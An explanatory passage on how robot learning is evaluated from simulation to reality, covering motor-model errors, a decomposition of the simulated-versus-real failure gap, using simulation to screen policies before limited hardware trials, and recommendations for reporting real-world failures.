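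Real motors have internal friction, take time to build up torque and weaken when they overheat or the battery runs low. To separate errors in modelling the motors from errors in modelling contact, Bjelonic (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, hung a robot up so that its legs swung freely. He compared the real joint movements with simulated ones under three motor models.

Delays and sensor errors matter most for fast movements. A robot running at 8 metres per second travels 16 centimetres during a 20-millisecond delay. Cameras can also shift slightly on their mounts, and joint sensors can drift.

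Engineers can reduce many of these errors by measuring the robot. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) adjust the simulator until its joint readings and actions have the same overall distribution as the robot's. With less than five minutes of robot data, this substantially reduced how far the real robot drifted off course. But five minutes of data won't include a rare event such as a loose screw, a snagged cable or a person stepping into the robot's path.

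### What a simulated failure rate leaves out

A failure probability estimated in simulation holds for that simulator and its distribution of starting states. With p(x) again standing for how often the starting state x occurs, and f(x) for the chance of failure from it,

real rate − simulated rate = Σ p_real(x) · [f_real(x) − f_sim(x)] + Σ [p_real(x) − p_sim(x)] · f_sim(x)

The sum containing f_real − f_sim is the error from incorrect physics, and the sum containing p_real − p_sim is the error from testing the wrong mix of starting states. Running more simulated episodes does not reduce either error.

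The DMC humanoid of Uesato and colleagues fell about once in 110,000 simulated episodes. Suppose someone built it, the floor was wet in one of every 1,000 real episodes, and the robot fell in half of those. Its real failure probability would be at least 1 in 2,000, about 55 times the simulated figure, so even a perfect estimate of the simulated rate would be of little use for predicting real falls.

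### Saving hardware trials

Simulation is still valuable because real trials are slow. In RoboDojo, 180 real trials took 202 minutes, or about 67 seconds each. At that pace, it would take 56 hours to run 3,000 trials, which is enough to bound the failure probability at 0.1% if none fail.

An engineer with 20 candidate policies and time for 200 real trials could give each policy ten. Ten trials without a failure put an upper limit of 26% on the failure probability. If the engineer first uses simulation to eliminate the 16 worst policies, the other four can get 50 trials each, and no failures in 50 trials lowers the limit to 5.8%.

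Choosing policies by their simulated scores risks rejecting a good one. Keeping only the best two acrobot controllers in simulation would have eliminated MC-PILCO, the only one that succeeded in every real trial. It makes sense to reject policies that fail badly under conditions the robot will certainly face, but to keep those whose simulated scores are close. The same approach works for saved versions of a single policy. In the soft-body study, one policy's success rate peaked after 5,000 training iterations and was lower after 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot.

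Simulation can also help engineers choose which real trials to run. If a search finds that the simulated robot falls when it is pushed during a turn, an engineer can repeat the push on the real robot, held in a safety harness. If the real robot also falls, that confirms the weakness. If it stays up, that is some evidence of an error in the simulator.

Real trials also reveal behaviour that, in simulation, may show up only as a lower score. One RoboDojo method, DM0, moved so erratically on the real robots that people had to monitor it closely or intervene.

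### Describing what went wrong

A real success rate is hard to interpret without details of the trials. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend that researchers:

- write down exactly what counts as success before testing
- start competing policies from the same positions, for example by overlaying a reference photograph on the camera image
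- alternate between policies in one session, without telling the evaluator which one is running
- report the number of trials and a statistical analysis
- describe the common and surprising failures, with their categories, frequencies, images and videos

Results on real robots can vary with who judges the trial and with changes in the lab. After watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then knock over the cup, two observers called the trial a failure and a third called it a success. A shirt-folding policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials failed all eight new trials from the same starting positions after the lab was reorganised.

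In another test, two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray. They succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 trials, too close to tell which was better. But when one policy failed, it was mostly because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it, while the other picked the bar up every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place. A user might well prefer one kind of failure to the other, and the success rates don't distinguish them.

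Some later studies follow parts of this advice. Chen and colleagues use image overlays to restore the same object layouts, have three people score each trial without knowing which policy is running, and publish the videos. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tests every policy from 20 matched starting positions per task and reports exact confidence intervals. These intervals can be wide, as 10 successes in 20 trials give a 95% interval from 27% to 73%.

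Counts of the different kinds of failure still seem less common, though nobody appears to have surveyed this. The main analysis in RoboDojo describes jittery movements, repeated useless actions and occasional dangerous behaviour, but doesn't report how often each occurred. A reader could check whether the failures match with such counts from both the simulator and the robot.
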